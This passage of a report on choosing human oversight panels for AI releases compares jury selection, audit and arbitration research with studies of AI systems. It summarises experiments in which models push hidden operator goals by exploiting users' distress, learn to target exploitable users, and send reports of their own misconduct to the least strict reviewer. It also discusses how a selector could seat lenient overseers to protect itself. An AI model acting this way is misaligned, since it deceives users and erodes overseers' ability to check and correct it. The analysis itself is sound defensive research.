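Neither measure would be a safe guide for an oversight panel that decides by majority vote. In the earlier example of a badly worded invitation, opponents of a release made up 50 percent of the public but 45 percent of the pool. That is an absolute disparity of five points and a comparative disparity of 10 percent, too small for most courts to act on. Yet it raised the chance that the panel would approve the release from about 43 to about 69 percent.

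The fair cross-section test also offers little protection for people who share an opinion. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court held that people whose opposition to the death penalty would keep them from applying the law were not a "distinctive" group, so courts could remove them from juries in capital cases. A similar rule for oversight panels would let a selector exclude AI sceptics as long as the panel had the right mix of age, sex and race.

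American courts have less freedom than citizens' assemblies to correct an unbalanced pool. *Jury Pools and Fair Cross Section Requirement* (Orlando and Chen, 2020) describes a federal district in Michigan that randomly removed one in five non-Black people from its jury list to make the list more representative. An appeals court struck the plan down in 1998 because it excluded people by race. Several courts instead replace each undeliverable summons with one sent to the same postal code.

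### Strikes and software that scores jurors

Once a venire reaches the courtroom, the judge and lawyers question its members. The judge can dismiss people for cause, for instance because they know the defendant. Each side can also use "peremptory strikes" to remove a limited number of people without initially giving a reason.

Lawyers use these strikes to remove people they expect to vote against them. The Appeal summarises a study of more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010, in which prosecutors tended to strike younger people and defence lawyers older ones. The lawyers had some grounds for this, since the study also found that older jurors were more likely to convict.

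When both sides can strike jurors, their strikes partly cancel out. Suppose a lottery draws 60 people for a 40-seat oversight panel, half of them inclined to approve a release. If a selector that wants approval removes 20 people, 12 of them opponents, the panel has 22 approvers and 18 opponents. If instead each side removes ten people and is right about six of them, the panel is split 20 to 20. A developer's AI system that could strike people alone would therefore have an advantage that neither side has in a jury trial, even if it were no better than a lawyer at guessing people's views.

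Lawyers can also use strikes to discriminate. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from striking people because of their race, and it later extended the rule to defence lawyers and to strikes based on sex. A *Batson* challenge has three steps. The objecting side points to signs of discrimination, the other side gives a neutral reason for the strike, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine. The rule is hard to enforce because the Supreme Court held in *Purkett v. Elem* (1995) that the reason given at the second step does not have to be plausible, so the outcome depends on whether the judge believes the lawyer.

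Some lawyers now use software that gathers information about prospective jurors, for example from public records and social media, and scores how favourable each is likely to be. The American Bar Association's ethics committee addressed these tools in Formal Opinion 517 (2025). It concluded that lawyers commit professional misconduct if they make strikes that they know, or reasonably should know, are unlawfully discriminatory, even if a client, a jury consultant or an AI program advised them to. Lawyers who use such programs should learn in general terms how the software ranks people.

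*Batson* may not be enough to catch discrimination by a learned model, because it is a test of a person's motive. A model that gives low scores to people from certain neighbourhoods may in effect be sorting them by race, even if race is not among its inputs. A lawyer could sincerely tell the judge that the strike was based on a low score, and neither of them might know what had produced it. Organisers of an oversight panel would learn more by checking whether the people a model rejects differ systematically from those it accepts, including in their views about AI.

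### How composition changes verdicts

Lawyers choose jurors with the case in mind, so comparing the verdicts of different juries does not show what their members contributed. A prosecutor with weak evidence, for example, might strike jurors more carefully than one with a confession. In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), the economists Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson avoided this problem by looking at everyone called for each trial, before lawyers struck anyone. Who was called on a given day was essentially random, so it should have been unrelated to the strength of the case.

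"The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials" examined more than 700 felony trials in Sarasota and Lake counties, Florida, between 2000 and 2010. Many of the jury pools had no Black members.

| Pool before strikes | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants about 16 percentage points more often than white defendants, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black member.

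A Black person in the pool did not always end up on the jury. Part of the effect may have come from strikes, because a prosecutor who uses one on a Black member of the pool has one fewer to use on someone else. The study can't fully separate the effect of strikes from the influence of Black jurors during deliberation. It also covers only two counties, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

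The overall conviction rate alone would have hidden the effect. If half of all defendants were Black and half white, the rates in the table would average 73.5 percent with an all-white pool and 72 percent otherwise. The composition of the pool mainly changed which defendants were convicted. An oversight panel could likewise approve a normal share of releases overall while being too lenient towards one developer.

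A later study by the same economists, *Politics in the Courtroom* (2019), is closer to the case of an oversight panel because it concerns political views. In Swedish district courts, lay judges nominated by political parties decide criminal cases together with a professional judge. Neither side can strike the lay judges, and the court in Gothenburg assigned them to cases effectively at random. Defendants with Arabic-sounding names were convicted substantially more often when a lay judge from the far-right Sweden Democrats sat on the case. Convictions in cases with female victims also rose when a lay judge from the Left Party sat on the case.

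Courts are reluctant to use general findings about jury diversity to draw conclusions about a particular trial. Garcia-Dorantes had not objected to his jury pool in time, so he had to show a reasonable probability that a properly selected jury would have reached a different result. An expert, Dr. Sommers, testified that racially diverse juries are less likely to convict. The Sixth Circuit set this testimony aside because it relied on racial generalisations and did not address the facts of the case. Garcia-Dorantes won because the evidence about his intent was weak enough that another jury could have decided differently.

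### What deliberation does to an initial majority

The best-known evidence suggests that jurors usually don't talk one another out of their first opinions, so it matters more who the jurors are. This evidence comes from *The American Jury* (1966), for which Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first vote in 225 criminal trials.

| First vote | Trials | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
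| All for acquittal | 26 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 to 5 for conviction | 41 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| 6 to 6 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 7 to 11 for conviction | 105 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| All for conviction | 43 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The initial majority nearly always got its way. This may understate the influence of discussion, since jurors often talk before they first vote.

If verdicts follow this pattern, deliberation magnifies a small shift in jurors' initial leanings. If each of 12 jurors independently has a 50 percent chance of favouring conviction at the first vote, the figures in the table imply a conviction in about 45 percent of trials. Raising each juror's chance by five points, to 55 percent, raises the conviction rate by about 11 points, to about 56 percent.

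In Gothenburg, lay judges from the far left and far right also pulled their more centrist colleagues' votes towards their own positions. A few people with strong views may therefore influence a decision through more than their own votes. This would be especially concerning for an oversight panel if a selector could identify enthusiasts who were also persuasive.

A jury's composition can also affect the quality of its discussion. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologist Samuel Sommers, mock juries considered the case of a Black defendant. White participants on racially mixed juries mentioned more facts of the case and made fewer errors than those on all-white juries. They were also more lenient towards the defendant before any discussion began, so the difference did not come only from what Black jurors told them.

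The standard of proof can push deliberation in one direction. In a 1988 study of mock juries, MacCoun and Kerr found that initially evenly divided groups tended to acquit when they had to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt, but not when they only had to decide which side had the stronger evidence. By analogy, an oversight panel that must refuse a release unless the developer proves it safe might resist a small tilt towards approval better than one that only weighs the arguments. But that protection would be weaker if 21 of 40 votes were enough, because a lenient majority could approve the release without persuading anyone else.

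## How an AI system could come to favour lenient overseers

An AI system that selected an oversight panel could favour lenient members for reasons that are harder to see than those of opposing lawyers picking a jury, who each know what the other wants. The company running the system might tell it to find a lenient panel. Ordinary feedback, such as reappointing the members who cause the least trouble, could have the same effect without anyone intending it. The system could also learn to recognise people who approve easily or, more speculatively, choose them on purpose to protect itself.

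### When the overseen choose their overseers

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certificate for false reports. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), far less than the cost of taking the required measurements.

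Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Of these, 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
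3. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. About 29 percent of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The gap was especially wide for particles in boiler smoke, where auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit and the engineers found 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for these particles fell just under the limit, as one would expect if they were making up a safe number.

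The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in 20. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants the researchers assigned to them than at plants that hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

Plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants reduced their emissions. A few plants with extreme readings under the old system account for part of this estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 percent of readings.

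The plants received all four changes together, so the experiment can't show that random assignment alone would have worked. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even if engineers checked some of the readings. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing.

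According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, software has assigned auditors to Gujarat's plants at random since March 2015. The software protects the audits because it runs a fixed lottery that leaves nobody, including auditors and officials, any say in who audits whom.

A developer that picks the panel judging its own models is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory under the old system. But leniency would be harder to prove on an oversight panel, because engineers can measure a factory's emissions again, while no instrument can measure how much risk from an AI model is acceptable. Organisers could instead give the same evidence to a second, independently drawn panel and compare the verdicts.

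A developer that used a language model to choose overseers could pass on its own preference in one sentence of instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how readily models follow such instructions when acting as customer-service assistants. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, and recorded which option each of 15 models recommended. They then told each model to steer customers towards the other option.

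Fourteen of the 15 models followed the instruction to push the less favoured option. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in about 2 percent of replies or fewer. The nine models with openly available weights pushed it in 54 percent of replies, compared with 14 percent without the instruction. Twelve of the 15 models also used a customer's distress or money troubles as an argument. In one example, a customer short of money asked whether to accept a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With it, the model cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

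The customers were invented, and no model had to choose between people. But a model interviewing volunteers for a panel would also receive personal information it could use for its operator's purposes, and the volunteers would not see its instructions.

Outsiders might not be able to tell from the interviews what the instructions were. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to detect whether a reply that pushed an option came from a model with a hidden instruction. On a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, the programs scored about 94 when the operator had only stated the goal, but 53 to 61 when the operator had also told the model to conceal it. Training on more varied examples raised the lower of these scores to 84. The researchers suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, which would make much of this detection unnecessary.

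### A reappointment loop

A panel can also become more lenient over time without any instruction or any AI. Suppose that after each of many rounds, 80 percent of the lenient members stay but only 60 percent of the strict members do. Strict members might resign because the majority keeps overruling them, or the organisers might prefer to renew people who seem constructive. A learned model that recommended renewals could produce the same gap if it scored members on how quickly they reached decisions or how often they agreed with their colleagues.

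Suppose also that the organisers fill the vacancies evenly, with as many lenient as strict newcomers. If *L* is the lenient share of the panel, then:

share of seats that become vacant = 0.2L + 0.4(1 − L) = 0.4 − 0.2L

Half of the vacancies go to lenient people. Adding them to the lenient members who stayed gives the new share, L':

L' = 0.8L + ½(0.4 − 0.2L) = 0.7L + 0.2

The share stops changing when L' equals L, at 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds. Whatever the panel's starting share, each round closes 30 percent of the remaining gap to that level.

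The table below shows a panel of 40 that starts with, on average, equal numbers of lenient and strict members. It assumes that lenient members vote to approve a release, strict members vote against it, and each seat changes hands independently of the others.

| Round | Lenient share | Average lenient members | Chance of at least 21 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20 | 44% |
| 1 | 55% | 22 | 68% |
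| 2 | 58.5% | 23.4 | 82% |
| 3 | 61% | 24.4 | 89% |
| 5 | 64% | 25.5 | 95% |
| Eventually | 67% | 26.7 | 98% |

Anyone who checked only the newcomers would find nothing wrong, because they are balanced in every round. The tilt comes entirely from who leaves.

Even a small gap between the departure rates of strict and lenient members can matter, because the panel's final balance depends on the ratio of those rates. In the example, strict members leave twice as often as lenient ones (40 percent against 20), so the panel settles at two lenient members for every strict one. If 95 percent of lenient and 90 percent of strict members stayed, the departure rates would be 5 and 10 percent and the panel would reach the same balance, but it would take about nine rounds to get halfway there instead of two.

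The loop also adds to any bias in the choice of newcomers. If 60 percent of newcomers were lenient, the panel in the first example would settle at 75 percent lenient. Fixed terms with no renewal would stop reappointment from making the panel more lenient, but strict members could still resign more often than lenient ones.

Arbitration in the American securities industry shows what happens when decision-makers depend on one side for their next job. Customers who have a dispute with their broker usually have to go to an arbitrator instead of a court. The industry's regulator draws a random list of candidates, and each side strikes some of the names. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019.

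If both sides knew the candidates equally well, their strikes would roughly cancel out, as with jurors. But brokerage firms take part in many cases, and some reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators, while most customers know little about the arbitrators on the list. An industry-friendly arbitrator on the list was 50 percent more likely to get the case than a consumer-friendly one. On the median claim of $240,000, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awards $33,600 less. The firms' advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the customer hired a specialist lawyer.

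Arbitrators earn money only when the parties choose them, so they also have a reason to rule more gently. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of this competition to the data. In the model, selecting arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by about $60,000. Firms' skill at picking from the list accounts for about 60 percent of that difference. The other 40 percent arises because arbitrators in general lean towards the industry to get work. This share is less certain, since the data can't directly show what arbitrators would have awarded without competing for cases.

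Members in the reappointment loop never change their views. On a real panel, strict members who wanted to stay might soften, and the panel would then become more lenient than the loop predicts. Higher pay could make this worse. In the arbitration model, doubling arbitrators' fees lowers the average award by $45,000, because losing work then costs them more. Auditors in Gujarat also received higher pay, but the plants could no longer replace them.

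### Learners that change whom they deal with

An AI model's training can create a similar loop. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the mix of data it later receives. The paper's main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click on. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict.

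Suppose the organisers score a panel-selection model on how well it predicts which members will complete their terms and be satisfied with the process. The model could raise its score by getting better at judging people, or by gradually filling the panel with contented people whose answers are easy to predict. If contented members also tend to be lenient, the panel becomes more lenient as the score improves.

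Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when a learner would take advantage of such an opportunity. In one of their tests, a very simple program chose in each round whether to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in that round but raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained the program to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should have learned to defect.

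Under ordinary training, the program did not learn to cooperate. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, and the programs often learned to cooperate. Cooperating in one round raised a program's score in the next, so the competition favoured programs that cooperated, even though their own training took no account of the future. Q-learning, another standard learning method, sometimes produced lasting cooperation without any competition between copies.

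Developers hold a similar competition whenever they try several versions of a system and keep the one with the best results. If they judge selectors by how smoothly their panels are working a year later, they may keep the version that seats the most agreeable people. This could happen even if no version had a goal beyond the current panel.

The researchers also simulated a news site where each recommendation could change users' interests and their loyalty to the site. Competition between copies of the recommender made it accurate sooner but also changed the audience faster. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, it shows that a training method can strengthen them, but not how large they are in real life.

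Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner inherited the results of its choices. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the simulated news site. An oversight panel could similarly use a different selector for each round, but the mixed results give little assurance that this would be enough. These experiments date from 2020 and used tiny programs, so they show that the mechanism can occur but provide little evidence about how today's language models behave.

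### Learning to recognise people who approve easily

Language models can learn to treat people differently depending on how easily those people give approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted by harmful behaviour, such as drug use or theft. Most of these users rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour.

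Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because the tests rarely contained the clues that triggered the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

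The experiment used simulated users. One language model wrote their backgrounds, describing the exploitable ones as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and another supplied their ratings. The targeting still appeared when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. The trained models were small by current standards.

The same ability would be more useful to a selector than to most chatbots in training. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid raters who score its answers, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. A selector that interviews or ranks volunteers learns about each one. It also doesn't need to persuade anyone, because it can seat the people most likely to approve.

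A few lenient volunteers could be enough to change a panel's decision. Suppose 8 of 400 volunteers would approve almost anything, and the rest are evenly split. If a selector seated all eight on a 40-member panel and drew the other 32 members by lot, an average of 24 members would vote to approve. The chance of reaching a majority of 21 would be about 90 percent, compared with 49 percent if the organisers drew all 40 by lot.

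*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that real users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. It looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant might distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or take over their decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This supports Williams and colleagues' assumption that some people reward responses that may not be good for them, though users who leave ratings may not be typical.

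The effect on training was less clear. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. When the researchers used a standard preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to artificial prompts, the rate of disempowering answers did not change substantially. The model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for such answers nor corrected for it.

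The timing of feedback also mattered. Ratings were well below average in conversations where users appeared to have acted on the assistant's advice, and these conversations often included signs of regret. Organisers who scored a selector on panel members' satisfaction straight after a meeting could miss such doubts. A better measure might be whether members still stood by their decision several months later, once they had seen how the released model behaved.

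### Deliberate selection by a model

In the cases so far, the system needs no goal of its own beyond following instructions or earning a good score. To choose lenient overseers deliberately, it would have to favour a particular verdict, recognise that the panel would judge it or a successor, predict which volunteers would deliver that verdict, and have enough freedom to seat them. The earlier calculations of tilt show that quite weak predictions would be enough, and the organisers decide how much freedom the system has. The main uncertainty is whether a model would use that freedom to protect itself.

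Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a related choice, whether models would report their own misconduct to a reviewer. They gave four models tasks designed to elicit misconduct, for example by including a leaked answer to a difficult problem. When reporting was optional, the models reported misconduct in only about 16 percent of the cases that called for it, and they never reported any as severe.

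The researchers then required or rewarded reporting, and this produced enough reports to show which reviewers the models preferred. When the choice was between an AI and a human reviewer, most models strongly favoured the AI. When the options were an AI and three humans (a junior, a senior and a lead reviewer), most reports went to the AI or the junior reviewer and almost none to the lead. The reviewers' descriptions differed only in their titles.

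Golchin and Wetter conclude that models tend to choose the reviewer they perceive as least strict. In their explanations, the models instead described their misconduct as minor and said an AI could deal with it more efficiently. Office habits could also account for the pattern, since people don't normally take small matters to the head of a department. But efficiency does not explain why one model, gpt-oss-120b, sent most of its reports to the junior human when it had all four options, since a junior employee is hardly faster than an AI.

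Choosing a reviewer for a single report is still very different from choosing a panel. The models could get some idea from the job titles of how strict each reviewer might be, whereas an AI system choosing a panel would have to infer this from what volunteers said or wrote. The experiment also does not show that the models expected a lenient reviewer to affect what happened to them later. It gives some reason to suspect that models prefer lenient oversight, but no evidence that a model would plan over several rounds to get it.

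Training may be able to change such tendencies. Golchin and Wetter describe research by Lee and colleagues (2026), who taught AI agents to report their own scheming. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. But a model that has learned to use a reporting tool might not choose a strict panel, so organisers would need to test that separately.

Researchers could test whether a model favours lenient overseers to protect itself by giving it the same volunteer profiles twice. The first time, they would say that the panel will judge the model itself, and the second time that it will judge an unrelated company's product. If the model chose more lenient people only when it was the one under review, self-protection would be a likely explanation. If it favoured lenient people both times, the cause would more likely be a general bias in how it assesses people. The test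 could still miss deliberate selection if the model recognised the test and chose differently for a real panel.

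## What language models do when they choose people

Employers already use language models to interview applicants and rank their applications, so hiring offers the closest evidence of what a learned model might do if it helped fill an oversight panel. In large experiments, AI interviews have led recruiters to better choices. But language models also favour some applicants for reasons unrelated to merit, including having used a language model to write their application.

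### AI interviews with human decisions

The largest experiment took place in the Philippines, where a recruitment firm was filling entry-level customer service jobs. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI disclosed that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to offer the applicant a job.

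Applicants received an offer in 9.73 percent of cases after an AI interview and 8.70 percent after a human one. On its own, that could mean the recruiters had become less careful. But applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to stay in it for at least a month. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the workers hired were no less productive. The firm's recruiters had not expected this. About 60 percent of them had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

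The revised paper attributes much of the benefit to consistency. Human recruiters differ in what they ask, which adds noise to the information they collect. The AI followed a structure but still responded to each applicant. An oversight panel could benefit in the same way, because all 400 volunteers in the invented example would have the same interviewer.

The AI interviewer had influence even though humans made the decision. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed than to people they had interviewed themselves, mainly because fewer of the AI's interviewees received low scores. So an AI that asked some volunteers easier questions than others could change whom a human selector chose, though nothing suggests that this AI did so.

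In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's report on an interview helps recruiters choose applicants. They worked with micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the researchers. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. All the recruiters saw the applicants' résumés and automated scores, and some also saw the AI's reports. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports.

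With the reports, 46 percent of the shortlisted applicants passed the final interview, compared with 29 percent without them. The sample was small, so the true benefit could be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. In a second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one job, the gap was 20 points, but that estimate is even less certain.

About 75 percent of the people invited to the interview did not complete it, and features such as education, experience and gender explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who dropped out. Motivation probably mattered more, since 21 percent of applicants who completed the interview and failed it reported a new job five months later, compared with 16 percent of those who had not completed it.

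A compulsory AI interview would add a second round of self-selection, which could skew an oversight panel even if an employer may be glad to lose half-hearted applicants this way. In the Philippines, 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. If the same share of the 400 volunteers refused, and all 20 of them opposed the release, the pool would have 200 approvers and 180 opponents. The chance that a plain lottery seats at least 21 approvers would then rise from about 43 to about 57 percent. This is the worst case for a refusal rate of 5 percent, but the rate could be much higher.

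### Demographic bias

Researchers often test for bias in selection by submitting applications that differ in a single trait, such as the applicant's name. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites earlier experiments that tested language models for bias by race, gender, pregnancy and political affiliation. Political affiliation is the closest of these to what matters on an oversight panel.

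The recent field experiments provide less direct evidence, because people made the decisions. In the Philippines, 3.3 percent of surveyed applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6.0 percent after a human one. This favours the AI interview, although applicants can report only the discrimination they notice. But according to Aka and colleagues, an experiment by Avery and colleagues (2026) found that requiring an AI-evaluated interview for technology jobs in the United States cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53 percent and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most.

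These results do not show how fairly a model would treat different groups if it chose people by itself. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 works on AI recruitment. They found none that established a system could safely make final hiring decisions, and none that evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

Quotas would limit some demographic bias in selecting an oversight panel, but a model could still favour certain people within each group, for example because of how they write.

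### A preference for AI-written applications

Xu and colleagues found that language models strongly favor their own writing over that of humans. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new one. It then compared the two summaries, which described the same qualifications, and chose which was stronger without being told who had written each one.

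The researchers measured bias as the percentage of pairs in which the model chose its own summary, minus the percentage in which it chose the human's. Since the two percentages add up to 100:

share of pairs in which the model chose its own summary = (100 + bias) / 2

After adjustment for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, five of the larger models had biases of 67 to 82 percent toward their own summaries. They would therefore choose their own summary over an equally good human one in about 84 to 91 percent of pairs. Two smaller models had biases of 12 and 28 percent, and the smallest showed no preference for its own work.

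The models may simply have written better summaries, so the researchers also asked 18 people to compare a sample. The three models in this check usually chose their own summary even when the judges preferred the human-written one. But only three people judged each combination of writers, so this evidence is weaker than the main experiment's.

Part of the effect may be a preference for AI writing in general. In comparisons between two models' summaries, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. None of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for itself over another model when the researchers used the human judgements as the standard of quality.

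To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues gave models ten résumés and asked them to shortlist four. The résumés were for five people, each with one version that had a human-written summary and one that had an AI-written summary. Across 24 occupations, the versions with AI-written summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

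Two simple measures reduced the model's preference for AI-written summaries over human ones. One was telling the model not to consider whether a human or an AI had written the text. The other was combining its vote with those of two small models that had little or no such preference.

| Model | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
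| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

All of these models are now old, and newer ones may have a stronger or weaker preference.

These experiments did not test the effect on oversight panels, so what follows is an inference. A model that ranks volunteers by their written answers may favour people who used AI to write those answers. If those people also tend to view AI more favourably, the panel will lean towards approval, even though the model is not selecting for leniency.

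Suppose half of the 400 volunteers write their answers with AI, and 60 percent of these AI users are inclined to approve the release, compared with 40 percent of the other volunteers. If the AI users are 23 to 60 percent more likely to be chosen, as in the hiring simulation, they will get about 22 to 25 of the 40 seats. This raises the chance of at least 21 votes for approval from about 43 percent to between 49 and 56 percent. The effect could be larger in practice, because the simulation had four places for every ten résumés, while the panel has only one seat for every ten volunteers.

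If the overseen system ranked the candidates, it might favour its own users in particular. Organisers could avoid most of this problem by asking multiple-choice questions, because the answers would have no writing style to reward.

That would also protect against volunteers who hide instructions to the model in their answers, a trick known as prompt injection. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied prompt injection in AI systems that help groups of citizens reach a consensus, where attackers could use it to amplify some opinions and suppress others.

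### Predicting political choices

To pick a panel that would reach a particular verdict, a selector would need to predict people's views. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested how well language models can do this, using data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes, such as investment in renewable energy versus a subsidised pharmacy scheme.

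The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the participants, then had each model predict the other participants' choices from their demographic details and political leaning. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7 percent of the time, and the next three about 70 percent. The models were generally more accurate than a simple rule that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's.

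These figures look much better than the weak correlations between people and their "digital twins" described earlier, but they partly measure how well a model predicts the more popular proposal, whereas a selector needs to know how people differ. If 77 percent of all participants prefer the same proposal in a pair, a model that always predicts that proposal will be right 77 percent of the time without being able to tell one person from another.

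The models also predicted some people better than others. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for participants with a college education than for those without. Three were slightly more accurate for younger people, while the results for men and women were mixed. The researchers had balanced the numbers in each comparison, so unequal group sizes alone did not cause the gaps. However, the study had few participants, and the models were much weaker than current ones.

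Unequal accuracy could distort a panel even if every group held the same views on average. Suppose half the 400 volunteers are graduates, and a model's predictions of leniency correlate with actual leniency at 0.3 for graduates but 0.2 for everyone else. A well-calibrated model gives people scores close to the average when it has little information about them, so fewer non-graduates get very high scores. If the selector seated the 40 people with the highest scores, about 29 would be graduates. A quota on education would correct this imbalance.

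### Asking a model to pick at random

A language model would not run a fair lottery if organisers asked it to pick 40 of the 400 volunteers at random instead of ranking them. To write a name, the model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software running it usually draws one piece according to those probabilities. The draw may be random, but the probabilities depend on the model's training and the wording of the request, and nothing ensures that every volunteer has an equal chance. Developers can also set the software to always take the most probable piece, which removes the draw.

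The order of a list can also affect what a model picks. Xu and colleagues randomised the order of the summaries because language models may favour whichever option comes first or second. Gudiño and colleagues showed their models each pair of proposals in both orders for a similar reason. Neither study asked a model to choose at random, but there is little reason to expect this bias to disappear when someone does. For example, if volunteers were listed in order of registration, a model that favoured the top of the list would favour the people who were keenest to sign up.

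Organisers could make these habits harmless by shuffling the volunteers with a real random source, numbering them from 1 to 400, and asking the model for a number without showing it who has which. Even if the model picked some numbers far too often, each volunteer would be equally likely to hold any of them:

chance of being picked = the sum, over all numbers *n*, of P(model picks *n*) × 1/400 = 1/400

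The model adds nothing here, because the shuffle was already a lottery.

A model that can run programs could instead call a random number generator and report the result, much as a clerk would operate fixed lottery software. Organisers would need evidence that it had run the generator and used the result, since it could also make up a random-looking list of names.

### AI interviewers that recruit AI graders

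AI interviewers already help choose people who influence how AI systems behave. Developers pay large numbers of workers to write example answers for their models and grade the models' output. These workers' judgements become part of the models' training, but the workers are not an oversight panel, since they have no formal say over what a system may do.

Mercor, a company that supplies such workers, built its AI interviewer in 2023, when it was still a general recruitment business, according to Contrary Research. Mercor's help page, *AI Interview*, says the AI asks questions about the role for around 20 minutes, produces a transcript and evaluates the applicant's performance. Mercor calls this the "standard and only method for screening candidates". Applicants can retake an interview up to three times, but they cannot ask for a human interviewer or see the transcript. The page also mentions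 hiring teams that review applications, so people may still take part in the decision.

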